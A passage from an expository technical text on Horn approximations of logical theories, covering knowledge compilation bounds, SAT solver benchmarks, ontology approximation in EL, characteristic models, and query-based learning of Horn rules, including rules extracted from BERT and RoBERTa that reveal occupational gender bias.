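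The exponential number of clauses in the original vocabulary does not depend on any unproven assumption. The limit on data structures assumes that non-uniform P does not contain NP, and the earlier result that no program can compute the bounds in polynomial time assumes that P ≠ NP. These assumptions can both hold even though the Exponential Time Hypothesis has been refuted, because they allow a satisfiability algorithm that takes more than polynomial but less than exponential time.

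An agent whose LUB is too long can use a weaker upper bound by stopping compilation early or by keeping only Horn clauses with at most a fixed number of literals. With 200 atoms, there are about 5.3 million Horn clauses of up to three literals, which a computer can easily store. But a three-literal limit would leave the bound empty in the cognitive scientist example, because each of the eight rules about cognitive scientists has four literals, and every Horn clause that the theory entails, apart from tautologies, contains all the literals of at least one of those rules.

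### Hard queries that the bounds can settle

Compilation would be of little use if the bounds settled only queries that were already easy to answer from the original theory. Inconsistent theories show that the bounds can also settle hard queries, although few people want to query an inconsistent knowledge base. The LUB of an inconsistent theory is also inconsistent, so the answer to every query is immediately "yes", whereas finding the inconsistency in the original clauses may take a very long time.

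For consistent theories, Kautz and Selman rely on Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani's 1986 theorem that, unless NP equals RP, finding a model of a set of clauses is intractable even if the clauses are guaranteed to have exactly one model. A problem is in RP if a randomized polynomial-time program never answers "yes" wrongly, and answers "yes" at least half the time when that is correct. Few theorists expect NP to equal RP.

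A theory with exactly one model is equivalent to a Horn theory that lists which atoms are true and which are false. This list is both the LUB and the greatest Horn lower bound (GLB), so a program can use it to answer any query in clause form in linear time. Unless NP equals RP, no program can answer all such queries quickly from the original clauses alone, because it could then find the model quickly by checking each atom, which the theorem rules out.

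An agent still has to do the hard computation behind these queries, but only once. If the theory has 200 atoms, an agent that asked about each one and stored the answers would have compiled the theory. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often an agent meets such queries.

### The experiment of 1996

Kautz and Selman tested their method on 40 random theories, ten at each of four sizes. Every clause had three literals, and there were about 4.3 clauses per atom, the ratio at which earlier experiments had found random theories to be hardest. Theories with many more clauses are usually inconsistent, and theories with many fewer rule out very little.

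Kautz and Selman used bounds made of single literals, which amount to lists of atoms that are true or false, instead of full Horn bounds. Full Horn bounds would settle more queries, but with single literals they could calculate exactly what share of random queries the bounds would settle. The sizes in the table are medians.

| Atoms | Clauses | Literals in upper bound | Literals in lower bound | Two-literal queries settled | Three-literal queries settled |
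|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 322 | 53 | 71 | 85% | 88% |
| 100 | 430 | 57 | 93 | 76% | 79% |
| 150 | 645 | 62 | 139 | 66% | 66% |
| 200 | 860 | 132 | 188 | 83% | 85% |

At 200 atoms, a random two-literal query has a 55% chance of containing a literal from the upper bound, which makes the answer "yes", and a 28% chance of containing no literal from the lower bound, which makes the answer "no". The remaining 17% of queries need general inference. The upper bound alone settles every single-literal query.

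Kautz and Selman then timed batches of 1,000 queries. They compared using Tableau, a fast theorem prover, for every query with using it only for those the bounds left open. For two-literal queries at 75 atoms, the bounds reduced the time from 258 seconds to 51. At 200 atoms, they reduced it from 12,962 seconds to 55. Compiling a theory of that size took about 65 minutes, roughly the time the bounds saved over 300 queries.

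The timings also provide evidence that the bounds settled hard queries. Without the bounds, a query at 200 atoms took 13 seconds on average. If the 17% of queries that the bounds left open had taken that long, they would have needed about 37 minutes per batch, but the whole batch took less than one minute.

### What faster solvers have changed

Satisfiability solvers are now much faster. *A Non-CDCL SAT Solver with Early Conflict Detection* (2026) reports that CaDiCaL 3.0.0 took 0.79 seconds on a laptop to show that a random theory with 200 atoms and 860 clauses had no model. At that speed, 1,000 queries would take about 13 minutes, compared with more than three and a half hours in 1996. The comparison is rough because it rests on a single theory, and testing a theory for consistency differs slightly from answering a query.

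Better algorithms account for at least as much of the general improvement in SAT solving as better hardware. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran 1996–2003 solvers on a 2019 computer and 2016–2019 solvers on a 1999 computer. The best old solver on the new computer solved 93 of 200 test problems, while the best new solver on the old computer solved 106.

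Faster solvers also speed up compilation. Every literal in the single-literal upper bound is true in every model of the theory, so once a program has found one model of a theory with 200 atoms, it needs to test at most the 200 literals true in that model. At 0.79 seconds each, these tests would take under three minutes, about as long as answering 200 queries directly. Compilation therefore still needs hundreds of queries to justify it, but a designer who can accept a delay of almost a second per answer no longer needs to compile a theory of this size.

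Larger random theories are still hard. CaDiCaL's time rose from 0.14 seconds at 150 atoms to 0.79 seconds at 200. *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026) reports a test of 100 random problems with three literals per clause. The solver Kissat took about eight minutes on average, and the older MiniSat solved only 56 of the problems within the limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. Structured problems can be larger and still easy. CaDiCaL took 0.06 seconds on one with 1,040 atoms.

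### Measuring what the upper bound leaves out

Schachte and colleagues measured how much information is lost with four kinds of upper bound:

- Horn clauses
- reverse-Horn clauses, which have at most one negated atom
- clauses with at most two literals
- affine theories, which consist of statements such as "an odd number of p, q and r are true"

Each of these four classes gives every theory a unique best upper bound and lets a program decide entailment in polynomial time. Unless P equals NP, any other class with both properties is contained in one of the four.

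The tests used three kinds of theory: theories whose models the program chose at random from all assignments to 24 atoms, sets of between 8 and 148 random three-literal clauses over 24 atoms, and structured problems such as sudoku puzzles. For each bound, Schachte and colleagues counted the models it added and measured the share of random queries it "dropped", meaning that the theory entailed the query but the bound did not.

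With 103 random clauses, about the same ratio of clauses to atoms as in 1996, each of the four bounds dropped fewer than 1% of queries. Out of almost 17 million assignments, the two-literal bound added one model on average, the Horn and reverse-Horn bounds four each, and the affine bound 211.

Schachte and colleagues argue that such theories are a poor test. Of their 100 random theories at this ratio, 75 had fewer than three models, and any theory with so few is already equivalent to a two-literal theory and to an affine one. The 1996 theories were less extreme. At 200 atoms, the median lower bound left 12 atoms free, so the typical theory had at least 4,096 models. But its upper bound fixed 132 atoms, and few everyday knowledge bases are likely to fix so many of theirs.

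On structured problems, the classes differed much more. The table gives the percentage of three-literal queries that each bound dropped.

| Problem | Horn | Reverse-Horn | Two-literal | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a map of seven US states with four colours | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Placing five queens on a 5 × 5 board | 4.2 | 81.6 | 8.4 | 85.8 |
| 4 × 4 sudoku, one square filled in | 0.9 | 25.5 | 2.8 | 28.1 |
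| 4 × 4 sudoku, four squares filled in | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Checking a piece of software | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The map-colouring example shows that counting models can be misleading. The reverse-Horn bound added only about 2% of all possible assignments, yet it could not answer any three-literal query. The main constraint in map colouring is that neighbouring states have different colours, and a clause such as "these two states are not both red" is Horn but not reverse-Horn.

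Schachte and colleagues suggest that Horn bounds do well here partly because people writing theories tend to prefer rules with a single conclusion. In their random theories, which don't reflect this preference, Horn and reverse-Horn bounds performed almost equally.

The choice of atoms can determine whether the LUB keeps all of a theory's knowledge or none of it. Suppose that at most one of 24 gates is shut. If each atom means that a particular gate is open, the theory consists of clauses such as "gate 1 is open or gate 2 is open". It has 25 models, but intersecting them produces every possible assignment, so the LUB is empty. If each atom instead means that a particular gate is shut, the theory consists of clauses such as "gates 1 and 2 are not both shut". These are all Horn, so the LUB is equivalent to the original theory.

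Affine bounds avoid the problem of size because they never become much longer than the original theory, but they can lose all of its knowledge. Schachte and Søndergaard explain why in *Boolean Approximation Revisited*. The number of models of a consistent affine theory is always a power of two, so if a theory has more than half of all assignments as models, its affine upper bound must allow every assignment. For example, the single clause "there is a hen or there is a dog" excludes only a quarter of the assignments, so its affine upper bound allows all of them.

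Storing both a Horn and a reverse-Horn bound gave the best results overall. The pair settles every three-literal query, and on the structured problems it left at most 2.3% of six-literal queries unsettled. Schachte and colleagues conclude that how well compilation works depends heavily on the knowledge base and the queries. One response is to adapt the bounds to the queries an agent receives. Russell Greiner and Dale Schuurmans did this in the early 1990s with a method that improves the bounds while the system is in use.

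### Approximating ontologies

Horn approximation has a close counterpart for ontologies, which are sets of definitions and general statements about concepts. One such ontology is the medical terminology SNOMED CT, whose logic, EL, leaves out "or" and "not". To use a richer ontology with a fast reasoner, people often delete whatever the reasoner's simpler language cannot express. Bötcher, Lutz and Wolter (2019), in *Ontology Approximation in Horn Description Logics*, note that the loss is typically neither analysed nor understood.

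Haga, Lutz and colleagues (2020), in *A Journey into Ontology Approximation*, give an example with two statements:

- Every job is a main job or a side job.
- Anyone who has a side job has a part-time main job.

EL can express only the second statement. Deleting the first statement also removes two conclusions that EL can express. One is that anyone who has a job has a main job, because the job is either a main job or a side job held by someone who also has a main one. The other is that anyone who has a part-time job has a part-time main job, for a similar reason. A complete approximation keeps these conclusions, just as a LUB keeps all the Horn consequences of a theory.

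Complete approximations can be infinite. Suppose every founder of a colony carries variant 1 or variant 2 of a gene, children inherit any variant that a parent carries, and carriers of either variant who take a certain drug fall ill. It follows that founders and all their descendants fall ill if they take the drug. No finite set of EL statements in the original vocabulary covers every generation. With a new concept, "carrier of one of the variants", three additional statements are enough: founders are carriers, the children of carriers are carriers, and carriers who take the drug fall ill. The new concept makes the approximation finite, much as the concept of a buff shortened an exponentially long bound.

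Haga and colleagues prove that some ontologies have no finite approximation, even when new concepts are allowed. Limiting how deeply statements may be nested guarantees a finite approximation, but it can be enormous. In one family of examples, the third member's approximation has at least 2²⁵⁶ symbols even when the depth is limited to three. Unlike the limit on data structures for LUBs, these results don't depend on an unproved assumption, but they apply only to approximations written in EL.

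Real ontologies may be more likely to have finite approximations. Haga and colleagues examined seven that use "or", with between 113 and 813 statements each, and proved that all seven have one. The approximations their general method produces are too large to use directly, but they expect that much smaller ones often exist.

The situation is worse for languages that can also express contradictions or statements about everything of a certain kind. The single statement "all of a vet's pets are healthy" has no finite approximation in EL, even if EL is extended to express contradictions. But if queries are limited to whether an individual belongs to a named concept, there is always a finite approximation that gives as many correct answers as any ontology in that language could. *Fitting Horn DL Ontologies to ABox and Query Examples* (2026) instead looks for a Horn ontology that fits a set of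 examples.

The query system PAGOdA uses two incomplete approximations to avoid having to find a complete one. A fast reasoner for datalog, which uses Horn rules, computes two sets of answers to each query (Zhou, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2015, *PAGOdA*). The first set contains only correct answers but may miss some, like the "yes" answers from a Horn upper bound, while the second contains all the correct answers but may include wrong ones. If the sets match, the query is settled. Otherwise a slower, complete reasoner checks the answers on which they differ, using only the relevant part of the data.

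In tests on eight ontologies, the two sets matched for 4,033 of 4,052 queries. But almost nine-tenths of the queries came from three ontologies and were mostly simple requests to list the members of a concept or the pairs in a relation. On one benchmark, the sets matched for only 16 of 20 queries. Queries for which they differed could also be slow. On another benchmark, with about 80 million facts, queries with matching sets took at most 13 seconds on average, while two that needed the complete reasoner took up to 8,000 seconds.

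## Finding Horn rules from examples or by asking questions

A program can only compile a theory that someone has written down. Often the only source is a record of past situations, or an expert or a program that answers questions. One can still find a Horn theory that fits the record or the answers.

### The tightest Horn theory for a set of observations

Kautz and colleagues treat each observed situation as a model. Their example can be set in a hen yard, where on three mornings Zoe notes whether there is a dog, whether there is a hen, and whether she hears squawking or pecking.

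| Situation | Dog | Hen | Squawking | Pecking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Tuesday | no | yes | no | yes |
| Wednesday | yes | no | no | no |
| Intersection of Monday and Tuesday | no | yes | no | no |
| Intersection of Tuesday and Wednesday | no | no | no | no |

Zoe never saw the last two situations. But the models of a Horn theory are closed under intersection, so any Horn theory that allows the three mornings allows these two as well. Further intersections produce nothing new, and the five situations are exactly the models of these clauses:

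- If there is a dog and a hen, there is squawking.
- If there is a hen and squawking, there is a dog.
- If there is squawking, there is a hen.
- If there is pecking, there is a hen.
- There is never both a dog and pecking.

This is the least Horn upper bound (LUB) of the record. It omits one regularity, that there was a dog or a hen every morning, because it allows an empty yard.

An LUB computed from a true theory is also true, but one computed from a record is only guaranteed to fit that record. For example, a dog and a quiet hen on Thursday would refute the first rule. Kautz and colleagues measure how well the rules fit the given data, not whether the data cover everything that can happen.

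### Keeping the examples instead of the rules

The rules can be exponentially longer than the data. Suppose there are thirty boats with two seats each, and at least one boat is always empty. Each seat has an atom that is true when the seat is taken. Stating the constraint in Horn clauses requires one clause for every way of choosing one seat from each boat, and each clause prohibits the thirty chosen seats from all being taken. That makes 2³⁰ clauses, more than a billion, and no smaller set of Horn clauses over the same atoms is equivalent.

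Kautz and colleagues instead store only the characteristic models, those that are not intersections of others. The boat example has 1,770 of them. In 30, one boat is empty and all seats in the other boats are taken. In the remaining 1,740, one boat is empty and exactly one seat in the other boats is free. All other permitted situations are intersections of these models.

Rules are sometimes much shorter, however. If the only restriction is that no boat carries two people, thirty prohibitions are enough. But there are more than a billion ways to put exactly one person in each boat, and each is a characteristic model. Kautz and colleagues suggest generating both representations side by side and stopping when the smaller one is complete.

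An agent can answer queries from the stored models in polynomial time by checking a clause's Horn strengthenings. The LUB entails the clause if and only if at least one strengthening is true in every stored model. The strengthenings of "there is a dog or a hen" are "there is a dog", which is false on Tuesday, and "there is a hen", which is false on Wednesday, so the LUB does not entail the clause. Checking only the original clause would give the wrong answer, because it is true on all three mornings but false in the empty yard, which the LUB allows.

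Stored models also make it easier to find explanations. Suppose Zoe wants to explain squawking and may assume a dog, a hen or pecking. She looks for a stored morning with squawking, finds Monday, and takes the assumptions that were true then, a dog and a hen. Every stored morning with both also has squawking, so together they are sufficient. Neither is sufficient alone, because Tuesday had a hen but no squawking and Wednesday had a dog but no squawking. This method takes polynomial time, whereas finding such an explanation from Horn clauses is NP-complete.

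*Reasoning with Models* (Khardon and Roth, 1994) extends the method to any propositional theory. It shows that a suitable set of the theory's models gives the same answers to Horn queries as the theory's LUB. For any fixed k, a larger set of models can also answer queries with at most k unnegated atoms per clause.

They also explain why the two boat examples differ so much. A theory over n atoms needs at most (n + 1) · t characteristic models for Horn queries if it can be written as a list of t alternatives, each of which makes certain atoms true and certain others false. "At least one boat is empty" is a list of thirty alternatives over sixty atoms, which gives a limit of 1,830, close to the actual 1,770. "No boat carries two people" has no short list of this kind. A short list is sufficient for having few characteristic models, but not necessary. Ten separate rules with nine premises each,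 over 100 atoms, require ten billion alternatives but have only 181 characteristic models.

### Learning from two kinds of question

A learner who can ask questions does not have to wait for informative examples. Angluin, Frazier and Pitt (1992), in *Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses*, give an algorithm that finds an unknown Horn theory using two kinds of question:

- A membership query describes a situation and asks whether it is possible.
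- An equivalence query proposes a theory and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample, which is either a possible situation that the theory excludes or an impossible one that it allows.

The algorithm keeps a list of impossible situations and builds its theory from them. For each one, it proposes every Horn clause that could explain why the situation is impossible and whose "if" part combines all the atoms true in it. The conclusion may be any atom that is false there, or the clause may be a prohibition. The algorithm later eliminates the clauses that are wrong, using possible situations that violate them.

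Suppose Zoe questions a farmer who knows two rules. If the gate is open (g) and the neighbour's dog is loose (l), there is a dog in the yard (d). If the gate is open and there is a dog in the yard, the hen escapes (e). The table follows Angluin and colleagues' example run but leaves out most of the counterexamples that only eliminate wrong clauses.

| Atoms true in the counterexample | Possible? | List of impossible situations afterwards | Rules that remain |
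|---|---|---|---|
| g, l, d | no | {g, l, d} | g, l, d ▷ e; and a prohibition on g, l and d together |
| g, l, d, e | yes | {g, l, d} | g, l, d ▷ e |
| g, l, e | no | {g, l} | g, l ▷ d; g, l ▷ e |
| g, d | no | {g, l}, {g, d} | g, l ▷ d; g, l ▷ e; g, d ▷ e |

In the third row, the farmer points out that the gate cannot be open and the dog loose with no dog in the yard. Zoe intersects this situation with the one on her list, which leaves only g and l true, and asks whether that is possible. The farmer says no, so she replaces the old entry with the smaller one, which removes an unnecessary premise from her rules. In the fourth row, the intersection leaves only g true. An open gate by itself is possible, so the new situation must break a different rule, and Zoe adds it to the list. Her three rules are now equivalent to the farmer's two.

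Simpler methods fail. A learner that never shortens the "if" parts of its rules could collect exponentially many rules that are correct but too weak. A learner that shortens each situation by removing atoms in a fixed order could keep finding the same rule forever.

Each situation on the list violates a clause that no other situation on the list violates, so the list is never longer than the number of clauses in the theory. For m clauses over n atoms, an improved version of the algorithm needs at most m²(n + 1) membership queries and about 2mn equivalence queries. With 100 clauses and 100 atoms, these limits are about a million membership queries and 20,000 equivalence queries, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations.

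Angluin and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn Horn rules using only one kind of question. Allowing two unnegated atoms in a clause, as in "there is a hen or a dog", makes learning as hard as learning clauses of any kind.

### Answering the questions from a record

Kautz and colleagues use this algorithm to extract rules from data, with a program answering the queries instead of the farmer. To answer a membership query, the program intersects all the recorded situations in which every atom true in the query is also true. The query is in the closure if and only if the intersection equals the query.

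Equivalence queries are harder to answer. The program first checks whether the proposed theory excludes any recorded situation. If it excludes none, the program tries random situations, looking for one that the theory allows but the closure does not contain. If the theory is wrong about at least one situation in a thousand, about 4,600 random attempts will find an error with 99% probability. The program's running time is polynomial in the size of the data, the length of the shortest correct theory and the accuracy required.

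The accuracy guarantee can be weak because it counts all situations equally. The rule that at least one of the thirty boats is empty excludes only 0.018% of situations, so a theory with no rules at all would meet an error limit of one in a thousand. Kautz and colleagues did not know whether an exact, non-random algorithm could also be fast. Blum and colleagues wrote in 2023 that an equally hard problem had been open for more than 40 years.

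### Questioning a language model

Blum and colleagues put the questions to neural language models instead of a person or a record. A neural network's answers need not fit any Horn theory, and Angluin and colleagues' algorithm may then never stop. Suppose the teacher's answers follow the rule that a yard always has a hen or a dog. An empty yard breaks this rule, so the teacher can give it as a counterexample. The learner then proposes that every yard has a hen, that every yard has a dog, and that no yard is possible. A yard with only a hen and a yard with only a dog together refute all three proposals. The teacher can then give the empty yard again, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

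Blum and colleagues' version detects that the impossible situation is an intersection of possible ones, so no Horn rule can exclude it. It records the situation as an exception and continues. The algorithm always stops, and it runs in polynomial time if there are few exceptions. In general, learning an LUB this way is as hard as learning arbitrary clauses.

The experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in missing words, each in a base and a large size. The 26 atoms covered five periods of birth, nine places, ten occupations and two genders. For each membership query, a program wrote a sentence giving a person's period of birth, birthplace and occupation, with the pronoun left blank. If the model's choice of "He" or "She" matched the gender in the query, the situation counted as possible. Batches of random situations replaced equivalence queries, and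 each run ended after at most 50, 100 or 200 batches.

With 200 batches, five rules appeared in all ten runs for all four models:

- No priest is female.
- No mathematician is female.
- No footballer is female.
- No banker is female.
- No nurse is male.

Earlier tests had already shown a clear bias for the ten occupations, so the rules confirm a known pattern. A run with 200 batches took between 12 and 16 hours. Blum and colleagues report how often each rule recurred, but not how often the extracted rules predict a different answer from the model's.

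Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) address this gap for decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no tests. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, they extract trees from a model with a method that guarantees, under certain conditions, that a tree will probably agree with the model on most cases. They again found occupational gender bias in models based on BERT.

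More recent research uses language models that can answer direct questions. In *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models*, Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues (2025) ask such models whether statements in EL, the logic of SNOMED CT, are true, for example whether every cat is a mammal that eats meat. The models they tested did much better on statements of the form "every A is a B" than on statements that also involve a relation, such as eating.

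### Rules the system has, or a summary of its answers

Rules extracted from outside a system could describe its explicit knowledge, which it derives with its own rules, or they could just be a short summary of its answers.

In *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples*, Ozaki compares extraction to knowledge compilation but warns that the result approximates a model's overall behaviour and does not explain its internal workings. The comparison is also limited because an agent that compiles a theory already has the theory, whereas a language model may contain nothing that corresponds to one.

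One could reply that it doesn't matter how Zoe gets her answers. She can use her three recorded mornings to give exactly the answers she would get from the five clauses. If explicit knowledge is whatever an agent can produce on demand, the clauses describe hers correctly. Kaplan and Schubert's belief machines fit this definition, since they may store information in any form.

Even on this reading, the rules from BERT and RoBERTa fall short, because the models only had to choose the likelier pronoun and were never asked whether a man can be a nurse. For one sentence about a nurse born in Europe between 1892 and 1934, the model gave "She" a probability of 79% and "He" 7%. The procedure treated this preference as a verdict that the nurse could not be a man. In all ten runs with 200 batches, the large version of BERT also yielded the rule that every female lawyer was born in Australia. That rule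 summarizes where the preferred pronoun changed, and is hard to see as something the model holds true.

Blum and colleagues also cite earlier findings that changing the tense of such a sentence changes the associations it reveals, but all their rules come from a single sentence pattern. The evidence that a system has a rule would be stronger if it gave the same answer however the question was worded, and if it also accepted what follows from the rule and its other answers. Magnini, Ozaki and Squarcialupi began to test this in *Actively Learning Ontologies from LLMs* by checking whether the answers of GPT and other models were logically consistent.
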